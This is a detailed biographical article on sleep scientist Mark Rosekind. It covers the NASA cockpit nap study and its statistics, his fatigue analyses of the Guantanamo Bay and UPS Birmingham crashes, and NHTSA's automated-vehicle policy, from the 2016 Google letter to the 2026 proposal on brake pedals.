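# Mark Rosekind: from fatigue research at NASA to automated-vehicle policy

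## Sleep research and the NASA cockpit nap study

Mark R. Rosekind is an American sleep scientist who studied pilot fatigue early in his career and spent much of his later career on car safety. He started at Stanford University, directed the Fatigue Countermeasures Program at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and left to found a consulting firm, Alertness Solutions. He was sworn in as a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on 30 June 2010 (School Bus Fleet, 2010). He became head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 22 December 2014 (NHTSA, *Mark R. Rosekind, Ph.D*) and stayed until January 2017. From 2017 to 2022 he was chief safety innovation officer at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company (American Academy of Sleep Medicine, *Mark R. Rosekind, Ph.D*). The National Sleep Foundation (2026) announced on 1 July 2026 that he had become chair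 of its board.

The NTSB investigates transportation accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but nobody has to adopt them. Sleep Review's *Mark R. Rosekind, PhD*, a magazine profile from about a year into his term, reports more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, 82% of them accepted. NHTSA, by contrast, sets the safety standards that new vehicles must meet and can order recalls.

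Human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect the safety of the systems they operate, connects these jobs. Fatigue here means a loss of alertness and performance caused by lack of sleep, long wakefulness or working against the body clock, the brain's roughly 24-hour timer for sleep and waking. The clock adjusts slowly to a new time zone, so a pilot may go to bed at local midnight while the clock is still set to noon. Even in a rested person, it produces two daily low points in alertness, one before dawn and one in the mid-to-late afternoon. Sleep debt is the total hours of needed sleep a person has missed over several days. Someone who loses an hour a night is about a full night short after a week.

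### Stanford, Yale and NASA

Rosekind began studying sleep as a second-year psychology student at Stanford, when he took a course called "Sleep and Dreams" taught by William Dement, who had been on the team that discovered rapid-eye-movement sleep in the 1950s. In *Awake at the Wheel*, an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, Rosekind recalled becoming a teaching and research assistant and then, after graduating, running sleep studies for three years under Dement's direct supervision. He earned a doctorate at Yale, held a fellowship at Brown University's medical school, and returned to Stanford to direct its Center for Human Sleep Research. Over those years, by his own account, his interest shifted toward people who do dangerous jobs while short of sleep.

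NASA's fatigue research began before Rosekind joined it. In *The NASA Ames Fatigue Countermeasures Program*, Rosekind, Neri and colleagues trace it to 1980, when John Lauber and Charles Billings set up a Fatigue/Jet Lag Program at Ames in response to a request from Congress. For ten years its scientists mostly observed short-haul, long-haul, overnight cargo and North Sea helicopter crews on ordinary duty to find out how much sleep they lost because of the work. In 1991 the program became the Fatigue Countermeasures Program and added the aim of putting its findings into practice. Its staff also analyzed fatigue for the NTSB, notably after a 1993 crash at Guantanamo Bay.

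The nap study was part of this change of direction. *Cockpit napping* (Graeber, Rosekind and colleagues, 1990), with NASA scientist R. Curtis Graeber as lead author, gave an early account of the study. *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues, 1994) reported the full results.

### The experiment

Pilots were already napping in the cockpit, although US rules did not authorize it. In an earlier study of three-person international crews, observers had seen naps on 5 to 20% of the flights that offered an opportunity to nap, depending on the schedule, and most of the naps appeared unplanned. Rosekind and colleagues wanted to know whether a short nap, planned for a quiet stretch of the flight, would make pilots more alert for descent and landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, co-sponsored their study and gave the participating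 crews permission to sleep.

Twenty-one volunteer pilots took part, flying Boeing 747s in seven crews of three. Researchers randomly assigned four crews (12 pilots) to a rest group and three crews (nine pilots) to a control group. The pilots learned their group only in Honolulu, the day before the intensive measurements began. All flew the same 12-day pattern of eight flights. Two NASA researchers rode in the cockpit on the middle four: Honolulu to Osaka and back, Honolulu to Tokyo, and Tokyo to Los Angeles. The westward flights were by day and the eastward ones by night, and each lasted about seven to ten hours.

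On each flight, every pilot in the rest group had 40 minutes to sleep in the cockpit seat during cruise over water, one at a time, while the other two operated the aircraft. The pilot who was to land the plane chose first and usually took the last slot. A researcher ended the rest at a fixed time, and the pilot then had 20 minutes for recovery and tests before resuming duty. All rest periods finished at least an hour before descent. Control pilots also had a 40-minute period but worked through it, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of sleep from the benefit of a break.

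Electrodes on the scalp and beside the eyes recorded brain waves and eye movements throughout each flight. On the first recorders, 400-hertz electrical noise in the cockpit appeared as false 10-hertz waves, in the middle of the band the researchers needed for judging drowsiness, so the manufacturer had to modify the equipment. From the recordings, the team counted "microevents" in roughly the last 90 minutes of flight. These were drowsy brain rhythms or slow, rolling eye movements that lasted at least five seconds.

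The researchers measured performance with the psychomotor vigilance task. The pilot watches a small blank window for ten minutes and presses a button whenever red digits appear, at unpredictable intervals of one to ten seconds. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. Pilots took the test at the hotel before each flight and three times in the air: before the rest period, soon after it, and just before descent. They took it again at the next hotel after every flight except the last.

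Pilots in the rest group slept in 42 (93%) of the 45 rest periods with usable recordings. On average, they fell asleep in 5.6 minutes and slept for 26 minutes. Four of the nine pilots in the control group also fell asleep, five times in total, during the period when they had been told to continue their duties. Two of these episodes lasted more than ten minutes. The pilots knew they were in a fatigue study, wore electrodes, and had two researchers with them in the cockpit.

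Control pilots responded 10 to 16% more slowly in the air than the nap group, with the largest difference just before descent. This is the most reliable performance result because it uses each pilot's median response time, which a few very slow responses barely affect. But the nap on a given flight cannot explain the whole difference. Averaged over the four flights, the control group was already at least 10% slower on the test before the rest period, though the two groups had performed alike on the first flight.

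The control group had 124 lapses in flight and the rest group had 81. The difference was larger near the end of the flight, when the control group had 120 microevents and the rest group had 34. In the last half hour, which covers descent and landing, the control group had 22 and the rest group had none. The benefit may have declined over the trip, since 28 of the rest group's 34 microevents came on the final night flight.

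The nap did not reduce the pilots' sleep debt. By the ninth day, 18 of the 21 pilots had lost at least four hours of sleep, and one had lost 22. The debt did not differ significantly between the pilots who were given a nap and those who were not. Rosekind and his colleagues therefore described the nap as short-term relief, in the same category as caffeine.

### Where "34% and 54%" come from

The study is best known for two percentages. Rosekind cited them as an NTSB member during a scandal over sleeping air traffic controllers, when he told reporters that "a 26-minute nap improved performance 34% and alertness 54%" (quoted in TIME's *Air Traffic Controllers*). The profile in Sleep Review attributes the same figures to the 1994 report.

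The 54% follows from the report's averages of 6.37 microevents for the control group and 2.90 for the rest group, since 1 − 2.90/6.37 is about 0.54. These are averages per pilot over the four flights. Because a few pilots had a great many microevents and others had none, the team replaced each pilot's count *x* with √*x* + √(*x* + 1) before averaging, a standard way to reduce the influence of extreme values. The 54% therefore compares these transformed scores rather than the number of microevents. On the transformed scale, a pilot with no microevents scores 1 and the captain with the most, 42, scores about 13.

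The 34% more likely comes from the last test before descent than from the lapse totals, since 81/124 gives a reduction of 34.7%, which would normally round to 35. *Alertness Management* (Rosekind, Smith and colleagues, 1995) gives improvements of 16% in median reaction time and 34% in lapses, and both figures match the differences in the 1994 report for that test. The lapses there are again on the square-root scale, and the percentage is how far the control group was above the rest group.

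Whatever its origin, a comparison of raw totals is unfair to the nap, because nine pilots produced one total and twelve the other. Dividing by the number of pilots changes the picture:

| Measure | Control group (9) | Rest group (12) | Lower in rest group by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses in flight, total | 124 | 81 | 35% |
| Lapses in flight, per pilot | 13.8 | 6.8 | 51% |
| Microevents, total | 120 | 34 | 72% |
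| Microevents, per pilot | 13.3 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Microevents, per pilot, square-root scale | 6.37 | 2.90 | 54% |

Replacing 34% with 51% would be misleading without further explanation. The lapse totals include the test before the nap, and two control pilots had 45 and 33 lapses, 78 of their group's 124. Without those two, the other seven averaged 6.6, practically the same as the rest group. Rosekind and colleagues found no significant overall difference in lapses between the groups and concluded more modestly that the nap kept *some* pilots from lapsing. The difference in microevents holds up better under the same crude check. Without the two control pilots who had the most (42 and 28), the control group still averaged about 7 per pilot, compared with 2.8 in the rest group.

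"Performance" in the slogan also refers to how quickly someone presses a button. The researchers did not measure how well anyone flew. They argued that anyone who misses signals on such a test may also miss them when flying, which is plausible.

### Limits, later research and the US rule

Rosekind and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied a single trip pattern and taken intensive measurements only on its middle flights, when the worst tiredness probably came at the end. They also noted that two extra people in the cockpit may have changed how the crew talked and behaved, and that they had not measured sleep inertia, the grogginess that can follow waking from deep sleep. Another weakness is that the main tests compare 21 individual pilots, although the researchers randomly assigned only seven crews. The three members of each crew shared every flight and layover, so they are not independent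 cases.

The study's most consequential limit was crew size. The crews had three members, so two stayed awake during each nap. The 1994 report has no data on two-pilot crews, in which one pilot has to stay awake alone while the other naps.

Later evidence does come from two-pilot crews. In *Investigating the causes and consequences of controlled rest on the flight deck*, Hilditch, Arsintescu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 120 long flights by 31 pilots of a European airline that lets pilots nap in their seats when they feel unexpectedly sleepy. The pilots did so on 70% of the flights. Just before descent, those who had rested responded faster, by the equivalent of about 11 milliseconds on a reaction time of 250, but they had no fewer lapses and felt no less sleepy. The researchers adjusted for night flying, earlier sleep and pre-flight scores, but the pilots chose whether to rest, so the comparison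 is weaker than a randomized one. It supports a modest benefit, well short of 34%. The researchers did not test the pilot left flying the plane, and they want further research on this.

The study came close to changing the rules in the United States. In the 1995 paper, Rosekind and colleagues wrote that the FAA, partly because of their results, had convened a working group to draft guidance that would permit cockpit rest, and that several foreign airlines had already adopted the practice. But in its June 2010 circular on fatigue, the FAA acknowledged that naps of 25 to 30 minutes help and still said that it "does not authorize such in-seat cockpit naps". US crews may sleep in flight only when extra pilots are aboard, so that two remain on the flight deck. That was still the position in November 2018, when *Controlled Rest* (Jackman, 2018) listed Europe, Australia, Canada and China among the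 places where regulators allowed cockpit naps for some or all airlines.

### Self-judgment and automation

The pilots' own ratings did not show the benefit. Every hour they marked their alertness on a ten-centimeter line, and their ratings fell over the course of most flights whether or not they had slept. Rosekind and colleagues took this as support for earlier findings that sleepy pilots tend to overestimate how alert they are. The report also cites two short papers that Rosekind wrote with G. E. Schwartz in 1988 on the related question of how people judge whether they have been asleep.

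The ratings alone are weak support, since the team had to average them because of missing data, and the rest group did rate itself slightly higher overall, just short of statistical significance. Hilditch and colleagues also found self-assessment somewhat useful. Each additional point on a nine-point sleepiness scale before takeoff roughly quadrupled the odds that a pilot would later take a rest, whereas the reaction test did not significantly predict it. People seem to have some idea that they are tired, but the NASA evidence suggests they don't notice how much their alertness has changed.

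The 1994 report touches on automation only as background, listing "various levels of automation" with constant noise and dim light as cockpit features that can make it harder to stay awake and vigilant. A year later, Rosekind and colleagues extended the point to round-the-clock work in general, writing that automated systems can add to the strain on the people who run them. The nap experiment tested neither claim, because it did not compare more and less automated cockpits. The NASA team also saw a benefit in automation, and suggested that two-person crews use it to help keep the waking pilot alert while the other one slept.

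## Fatigue in accident investigation, from Guantanamo Bay to the NTSB

The researchers in the nap study recorded drowsiness as it happened, but accident investigators arrive later and have no blood test for how sleepy a pilot was. Rosekind's team at NASA faced this problem when the NTSB asked it to analyze the crash of a cargo plane at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba.

### The crash of Flight 808

On 18 August 1993, American International Airways Flight 808, a DC-8 freighter, hit level ground about a quarter of a mile from the runway at the US naval air station. The crash happened at 4:56 p.m., in daylight and good visibility. The impact and fire destroyed the airplane, but all three crew members survived with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA about the accident.

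The crew had worked through the two previous nights. Albright's *case study american international airways 808* (2014) reproduces the schedule from the NTSB's accident report. The captain and first officer started work in Atlanta at 11 p.m. on 16 August and finished in Dallas at noon the next day. After 11 hours off, they flew all night again and landed in Atlanta at 7:52 a.m., expecting to be free until late that evening. The captain was on his way home when the company called him back. Another airplane had broken down, and his crew was to fly its freight from Norfolk, Virginia, to Guantanamo Bay and then return the empty plane to Atlanta.

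The crew had been on duty for about 18 hours when they crashed. The captain had been awake for 23.5 hours, the flight engineer for 21 and the first officer for 19. The captain had last slept for only five hours, waking at about 5:30 the previous afternoon.

The crew first asked to land on runway 28, but the captain then chose runway 10 "just for the heck of it to see how it is". That runway begins three-quarters of a mile from Cuban airspace, so pilots have to make a tight, low turn and straighten out almost over the runway's edge. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61 N814CK, Wednesday 18 August 1993* records that the guard-tower strobe light that normally marks the boundary was out of order that day, and that neither the crew nor the tower controller knew.

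The NTSB calculated that by the time the captain began his final turn, he could no longer complete the approach. He could still have climbed away and tried again. Instead he banked more steeply, from less than 30 degrees to more than 50 in the last seven seconds. A steeper bank raises the speed an airplane needs to stay in the air, but his airplane was slowing down, and it stalled, rolled and fell.

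### Inferring fatigue after the event

In *Analysis of Crew Fatigue in AIA Guantanamo Bay Aviation Accident*, Rosekind, Gregory and colleagues (1994) first asked whether the crew was likely to have been fatigued, leaving aside how they had flown. They looked at accumulated sleep loss, continuous hours awake and the time of day. They drew on the investigators' factual reports and the crew's statements, using averages and conservative estimates where these differed. All three factors indicated fatigue. The whole crew was short of sleep, had been awake for a very long time and had slept at hours when the body clock works against sleep. They also crashed during the afternoon low point in alertness.

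The team then looked for known effects of fatigue in what the crew had said and done. In the cockpit voice recording, they found poor decisions, slow responses and fixation on a single problem. One of the NASA researchers testified that he had counted seven comments about the strobe light in the transcript. Amid these comments, another crew member doubted aloud that they would make it, but the captain disregarded the warning. The captain testified that he had felt "lethargic and indifferent" just before the crash.

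The sleep history is the stronger part of this argument, but it shows only that the crew was vulnerable. The errors are harder to interpret, because rested pilots also fixate and make bad decisions, and an analyst who knows that a crew has been up all night can easily attribute its mistakes to tiredness. The errors on Flight 808 also had other possible explanations. The NTSB doubted that anyone could fly a heavy jet through that approach while staying out of Cuban airspace and avoiding dangerously steep banks. The pilots may well have kept mentioning the light because it was switched off and they could not find it. Rosekind and his colleagues concluded, with suitable caution, that the evidence "supports the hypothesis" that fatigue had affected specific actions in the accident.

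In January 1994 the NTSB published a study of 37 major airline accidents in which human performance had played a part. The number and types of errors differed significantly with how long the pilots had been awake. This pattern makes fatigue a more plausible explanation for any one crash, but it cannot show whether a rested crew would have made the same mistake.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Guantanamo Bay accident begins with the crew's impaired judgment, decision-making and flying abilities "due to the effects of fatigue", then lists the captain's failures to assess the landing conditions, avoid the stall and recover from it. Rosekind (2011), in *Examining Fatigue in an Accident Investigation*, called this the first aviation accident for which the NTSB had cited fatigue as a probable cause. Aviation Week's *NTSB AND FATIGUE IN AIRCRAFT ACCIDENTS* claims that the agency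 had never cited fatigue even as a contributing factor in an earlier accident, but the NTSB's own letter records that it did so for an airline accident at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, in April 1993.

The crew's long day was legal. Within the United States, the company could not have scheduled its pilots for more than eight hours of flying or 16 hours of duty in a 24-hour period. But Guantanamo Bay counted as an international destination, so the limits were 12 hours of flying and 24 of duty, and no limit applied to the flight home with an empty plane. The company's chief executive told investigators that to stay competitive it often had to "work everything right to the edge" of the rules. The NTSB named the rules as a contributing factor. It asked the FAA to count such empty flights toward pilots' limits and to speed up a revision of the rules based on sleep research. John Lauber, a co-founder of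 NASA's fatigue program, was one of the four board members behind that request.

### Alertness Solutions

Rosekind started Alertness Solutions, a consulting firm in Cupertino, California, in 1998 and was its president and chief scientist until he joined the NTSB. The firm advised clients in transportation, energy, healthcare and government on managing fatigue, according to AllGov's *Officials*. Thomasnet's *Dr. Mark R. Rosekind Sworn in as NTSB Member*, which carries the agency's announcement, adds law enforcement, elite athletes and military groups to the settings in which he had worked. Neither AllGov nor his official NTSB biography, *Honorable Mark R. Rosekind, PhD*, names the firm's clients or reports results, so there is little basis for judging what the advice achieved.

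### On the safety board

Rosekind became one of the NTSB's five members in June 2010 and voted on all kinds of accidents. According to AASM's *Rosekind Bio* (2024), he went to the scene of seven major accidents and took part in almost 50 board meetings on accidents. He went to the 2011 crash at the Reno air races. AllGov also lists the 2014 collision near Orland, California, among his investigations. A FedEx truck hit a bus head-on, killing ten people, including five students on their way to visit a university.

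In the 2011 speech, to an FBI conference on aviation safety, Rosekind used Flight 808 as a teaching case, showing the crew's sleep history and then their errors, in the same order as the NASA analysis. He now added sleep disorders to the factors an investigator should check. A 2008 crash that killed eight people at Owatonna, Minnesota, showed how these factors can vary from person to person. Both pilots had slept too little and started early, but the captain also needed an unusual amount of sleep, while the first officer had insomnia and was medicating himself with a prescription sleeping drug. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's decision to abandon the landing when too little runway remained, and cited fatigue as a contributing factor.

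Some of his figures were less precise than the research behind them. In the same speech, he put the effect of fatigue at 20 to 50% or more for reaction time, judgment, memory and mood alike. These are so different that a single range is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

In *Managing Fatigue in Aviation* (Rosekind, 2012), a talk to charter operators, he returned to the problem of judging one's own alertness, showing a graph in which people's reports of their alertness differed from physiological measurements. He also presented the NASA nap study as an example of a personal strategy against fatigue. He noted that the NTSB wanted operators to teach their staff about naps and caffeine but had not recommended any particular strategy.

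Rosekind also worked on fatigue in road accidents. In a March 2012 talk, Rosekind (2012) described a 2009 crash near Miami, Oklahoma, that killed ten people. A truck with its cruise control set at 69 mph ran into a line of slowing and stopped cars without braking. The driver had slept at night during three weeks off, then slept for three to five hours before a shift that began at 3 a.m. The NTSB found that the driver's fatigue was the probable cause.

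Rosekind also campaigned against impaired driving. AllGov credits him with persuading his fellow NTSB members to recommend that states lower the legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers from .08 to .05. To illustrate the effects of fatigue, his 2011 slides compared the performance of people with sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, to that of someone with a blood-alcohol level of .06 to .08.

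These talks covered technology only briefly. The 2011 speech and *Managing Fatigue in Aviation* both list "Vehicle and Environmental Strategies" among seven kinds of solution, but they then discuss work schedules, education and company fatigue-management programs in detail and don't return to the vehicle.

### UPS Flight 1354

Near the end of Rosekind's term, the board considered the crash of UPS Flight 1354, which involved both tired pilots and a misused autopilot. The cargo plane, an Airbus A300, came down short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, at 4:47 a.m. on 14 August 2013, killing both pilots.

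According to the NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014), the main runway was closed until 5 a.m., which left a shorter one without a ground signal to guide the descent. The flight computer could calculate a descent path for the autopilot to follow, but the pilots had left a leg from earlier in the flight in its flight plan, which made the calculated path meaningless. When the autopilot did not start down the path, the captain, without telling the first officer, switched it to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent.

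In that mode, the pilots themselves had to level off at 1,200 feet above sea level unless they could see the runway. The captain was descending at 1,500 feet per minute, too fast for a stable approach. The first officer did not call out the minimum altitude, and the captain descended below it. They saw the runway about five seconds before the plane hit trees. An automated voice could have announced the minimum altitude, but UPS had not activated that alert.

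*'Sooo tired'* (Werfelman, 2014) describes how differently the two pilots had prepared for the night. The first officer had kept to daytime hours during a 62-hour layover before a run of night flights. Her husband said she usually slept at least nine hours, and investigators calculated that by the morning before the crash she was more than nine hours short of sleep. She then had 14.5 hours off but gave herself only about 5.5 hours in which to sleep. During that break, she texted a friend that she had fallen asleep on every leg the night before. The captain had time for eight hours' sleep that day and had napped before the previous night's duty, so his only risk factor for fatigue was the hour of the flight.

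The reasoning from Guantanamo Bay leads to different conclusions about these two pilots. The first officer had lost sleep and was flying at the body clock's lowest point, and her missed calls were consistent with both. The board found that she was fatigued and that this had likely contributed to her errors. The captain had made similar mistakes on this kind of approach during training, which weakened the case for blaming fatigue this time. The board found only that fatigue "may have been present" in his case. It named the crew's decision to continue an unstable approach and their failure to monitor their altitude as the probable cause. The NTSB's *Wreckage of Flight 1354* lists the first officer's fatigue among the contributing factors, along with the captain's poor performance, which the board thought was likely due to factors such as fatigue, distraction or confusion.

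In a concurring statement, Rosekind wrote of "fatigue's pivotal role in the events causing this accident". "Pivotal" is stronger than the formal findings, especially those about the captain. The passages Werfelman quotes are about sleep loss and the body clock, and do not mention the autopilot.

*Safety board finds multiple errors in UPS crash* (Lowy, 2014) reports that UPS rejected the finding about fatigue, objecting that the captain had not flown in the ten days before the trip and that the first officer had been off for eight of the previous ten days. But time off is weak evidence of sleep, as the first officer's layover shows.

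The board faulted her for not reporting that she was too tired to fly. But UPS deducted time from a pilot's sick leave if a review found the pilot responsible for the fatigue, and in a union survey, 88% of pilots said they feared unwelcome scrutiny if they called in tired. The board asked the company and the union to examine whether the system really was nonpunitive. It also asked the FAA to ensure that crews discuss fatigue before every overnight flight. In *Too Tired to Fly*, Goglia (2014), a former board member, wanted the review to be independent and suggested that a woman in a mostly male workforce might have felt extra pressure not to call in.

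### The power to recommend

The NTSB also wanted the FAA to limit cargo pilots' hours more strictly. In December 2011, the FAA had issued new, science-based limits on flight and duty time, but only for passenger airlines. Rosekind discussed the exclusion a few months later in a speech to cargo pilots, *Perspectives on Flight Time/Duty Time for All-Cargo Operations* (Rosekind, 2012). He argued that pilots have the same brains, sleep needs and body clocks whatever they fly, and quoted the NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, as saying that "a tired pilot is a tired pilot". The FAA estimated that including cargo airlines would cost $550 million over 12 years, and UPS opposed the change.

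The Birmingham crash did little to support the NTSB's argument for extending the new limits to cargo pilots, because the crew's schedule would have complied with them. Robert Sumwalt, another member, said the board still wanted cargo pilots to have the same protection but would not "sacrifice our credibility" by using this accident to argue for it. By 2012, the NTSB had issued about 200 recommendations on fatigue, which had been on its list of most wanted improvements since 1990, but it could not order the FAA to adopt any of them. The board had pressed for limits based on sleep research in 1994, after a freighter crashed at Guantanamo Bay. The FAA issued such limits in 2011 but exempted freighters.

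## Automated-vehicle policy at NHTSA, 2014–2017

At NHTSA, Rosekind could order changes rather than only recommend them, but the regulatory system relies first on manufacturers. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are binding performance rules for new vehicles, covering equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every standard in force on the day of manufacture. No official checks a model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards. The agency can also order a recall over a dangerous defect, even if the vehicle meets every standard.

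A manufacturer whose design does not meet a standard can apply for an exemption under rules known as Part 555. One way to qualify is to show that the design is as safe as the one the standard requires. An exemption on this basis lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, enough for a trial fleet but not for mass production.

Under Rosekind, NHTSA forced some safety measures on companies and negotiated others. Airbag inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata had exploded and killed people with metal fragments. In May 2015 the agency got Takata to declare the inflators in about 34 million US vehicles defective, and that November it took charge of the order and pace of repairs. For automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, NHTSA sought a voluntary commitment, and in March 2016, 20 carmakers agreed to make the system standard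 by September 2022. Rosekind later told the Association for Psychological Science that this was at least five years faster than regulation, though NHTSA had estimated three years in 2016. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026) describes the system as standard on almost all light vehicles. But current systems still work less well at high speed and in low light, and the agency has proposed delaying a stricter, binding standard for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031.

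### The letter to Google

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The company wanted to leave them out because passengers might try to override the computer and make the car less safe. This human-factors argument treats the person on board as a hazard, whereas most safety engineering had treated the driver as the backup. The Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016) reports that California's draft rules of December 2015, by contrast, required a steering wheel and a human ready to take over.

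NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied to Google on 4 February 2016. The regulations define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car could fit that definition. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless, apply it to the computer, or treat the front left seat as the driver's position whoever sat there. NHTSA (2016) chose the computer, reasoning that if no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" is doing the driving.

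This part made headlines, such as IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver*. It settled less than it appeared to, because the standard for brakes requires the driver to activate them "by means of a foot control". Google's computer could work the brakes, but not with a foot, and the car had no pedal. Hemmersbaugh explained that an interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot contradict its plain wording. To remove the pedal requirement, NHTSA would have to amend the standard, which means publishing a proposal and considering public comments.

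NHTSA had no way to test whether the car met some other requirements. One standard, for example, says that the driver must be able to reach certain controls and see certain warning lights. NHTSA agreed that these provisions could refer to the computer, but it had no test for whether a warning light is "visible" to a computer. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency uses its own tests to check those certifications. Without a test, it could not have disproved a declaration by Google that its car complied, so it refused to conclude that the car met those requirements until it could verify them.

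The federal standard for turn signals requires them to switch off when the steering wheel turns back. Google's car instead switched them off by sensing the position of the steering rack, the part that turns the wheels. NHTSA accepted that this served the standard's purpose and agreed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. But the turn-signal standard also requires a manual way to cancel the signal, and Google's car had none.

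NHTSA invited Google to apply for exemptions in the meantime. It limited the letter to the design Google had described and reserved the right to revoke it. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation "significant", but IndustryWeek also quotes him as saying that manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the federal standards.

### The brake pedal ten years later

NHTSA did not propose removing the pedal requirement until 26 June 2026. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency took an intermediate step in 2022, when it revised 13 crash-protection standards and defined "manually operated driving controls". The 2026 proposal uses that definition. Vehicles with such controls would still need a brake pedal, while those designed never to have a human driver would not.

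The proposal also includes a stopping-distance test for cars without a brake pedal. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), testers measure stopping distance in an ordinary car from the moment someone applies force to the pedal. In a car without a pedal, they would measure it from the moment the computer sends the electronic command to brake. The command would have to come from a system on board the vehicle, and the permitted distances would stay the same.

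NHTSA proposes that the brake warning light be visible to passengers in every seat, so that they can decide whether to use the vehicle. This largely avoids the question of what a computer can see. Sidley notes that the agency is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers could tell a moving car to stop, although their ability to intervene was Google's main concern in 2015.

The proposal also would not test whether the computer brakes when it should. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's current head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. That looks optimistic, because the work had not yet reached a formal proposal according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

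The pedal requirement remains in force. NHTSA (2026) extended the period for public comment to 26 August, and by early December it had not announced a final rule. A company that wants to sell a car without a pedal still needs an exemption. Other standards discussed in the Google letter are also under revision. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that the agency announced proposed changes to the lighting standard on 23 October.

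### The 2016 federal policy

NHTSA issued a preliminary policy statement on automated vehicles in May 2013, before Rosekind arrived. The statement defined levels of automation, up to a car that drives an entire trip with no person expected to take control. The agency advised states not to allow self-driving vehicles on public roads except for testing.

The Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, published in September 2016, was more favorable to deployment and set out more for manufacturers to do. It applied mainly to vehicles that can monitor the road themselves, including those that still need a human to take over on request. NHTSA asked companies to submit a voluntary safety assessment letter before testing a new system on public roads, stating whether they had followed the guidance on each of 15 points. Some points concerned driving, such as the conditions in which the system was designed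 to work, how it detected and responded to objects, and what it did when something failed. Others covered cybersecurity, crash protection, privacy, data recording and ethical choices. NHTSA said it might later make the letter compulsory.

The human-machine interface, through which a vehicle and the people in and around it exchange information, was the point closest to Rosekind's training. At a minimum, the vehicle was to indicate whether the automated system was working, engaged, unavailable or malfunctioning, and when the human needed to take over. For vehicles that relied on this handover, NHTSA asked companies to consider monitoring whether the driver was paying attention. In its guidance on failures, the agency told them to allow for a human who was inattentive, drunk or drowsy, whatever the law required of drivers.

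The policy also covered a simpler kind of automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. NHTSA urged makers of these systems to assess the risk of complacency, in which drivers trust the system too much and stop supervising it. In a bulletin on defects issued at the same time, the agency warned that it might treat a system as defective if the system did not adequately account for distracted drivers failing to retake control.

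A model state policy divided responsibility between the states and the federal government. States would continue to license human drivers, register vehicles, enforce traffic laws and set rules on insurance and liability. NHTSA wanted sole authority over vehicle safety, including the performance of the driving software. This division is harder to apply when the software is the driver, since states license drivers and the federal government regulates equipment.

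The last part of the policy discussed powers that NHTSA did not have, some of which would require a new law. One was approval before sale, as in aviation, where the FAA certifies a new aircraft type before airlines can fly it. This would have replaced self-certification for automated vehicles and closed the gap in the Google letter, because a company would have had to satisfy the regulator before selling anything. It would also have been slow, since the FAA took about eight years to certify the Boeing 787. Other options were an emergency power to order a dangerous vehicle off the road, authority over software changes after sale, and a higher limit on exemptions.

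In September 2017, after the change of government, the department under Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* reduced the 15 points to 12, leaving out privacy, ethics, and registration and certification, and omitted the discussion of new powers. Companies could choose to publish a self-assessment, but they did not have to send it to NHTSA or wait before testing. The new guidance still included the human-machine interface, but it no longer covered cars that a human has to supervise. It therefore dropped the warning about complacency, which mattered most for those cars.

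NHTSA still relies on guidance from that period. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* (2026), the agency describes the guidance it is drafting as the first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. A later attempt to trade exemptions for more reporting also failed. NHTSA withdrew it in June 2026, on the same day it proposed the brake-pedal change, after companies indicated that few would take part.

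### The 94% argument

Rosekind's main argument for automation was the scale of human error. He told the Association for Psychological Science that 94% of crashes "are related to a human choice or error", and that understanding these errors gives engineers specific problems to solve. The figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, in which NHTSA investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They assigned each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the events that led to it.

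Santokh Singh, summarizing the survey for NHTSA in 2015, attributed the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes, to vehicles in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown. Singh cautioned that the critical reason was not the cause of the crash and did not assign fault. If a driver misjudges a gap at a badly designed junction, the survey can record a driver error, even if the design leads many people to make the same mistake.

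Failures to recognize a hazard, including inattention, accounted for 41% of the crashes attributed to drivers, and bad decisions, such as driving too fast, accounted for 33%. Only 7% came from failures to act at all, mostly because the driver was asleep. The survey probably understates the role of fatigue because it left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when the body clock makes people sleepiest.

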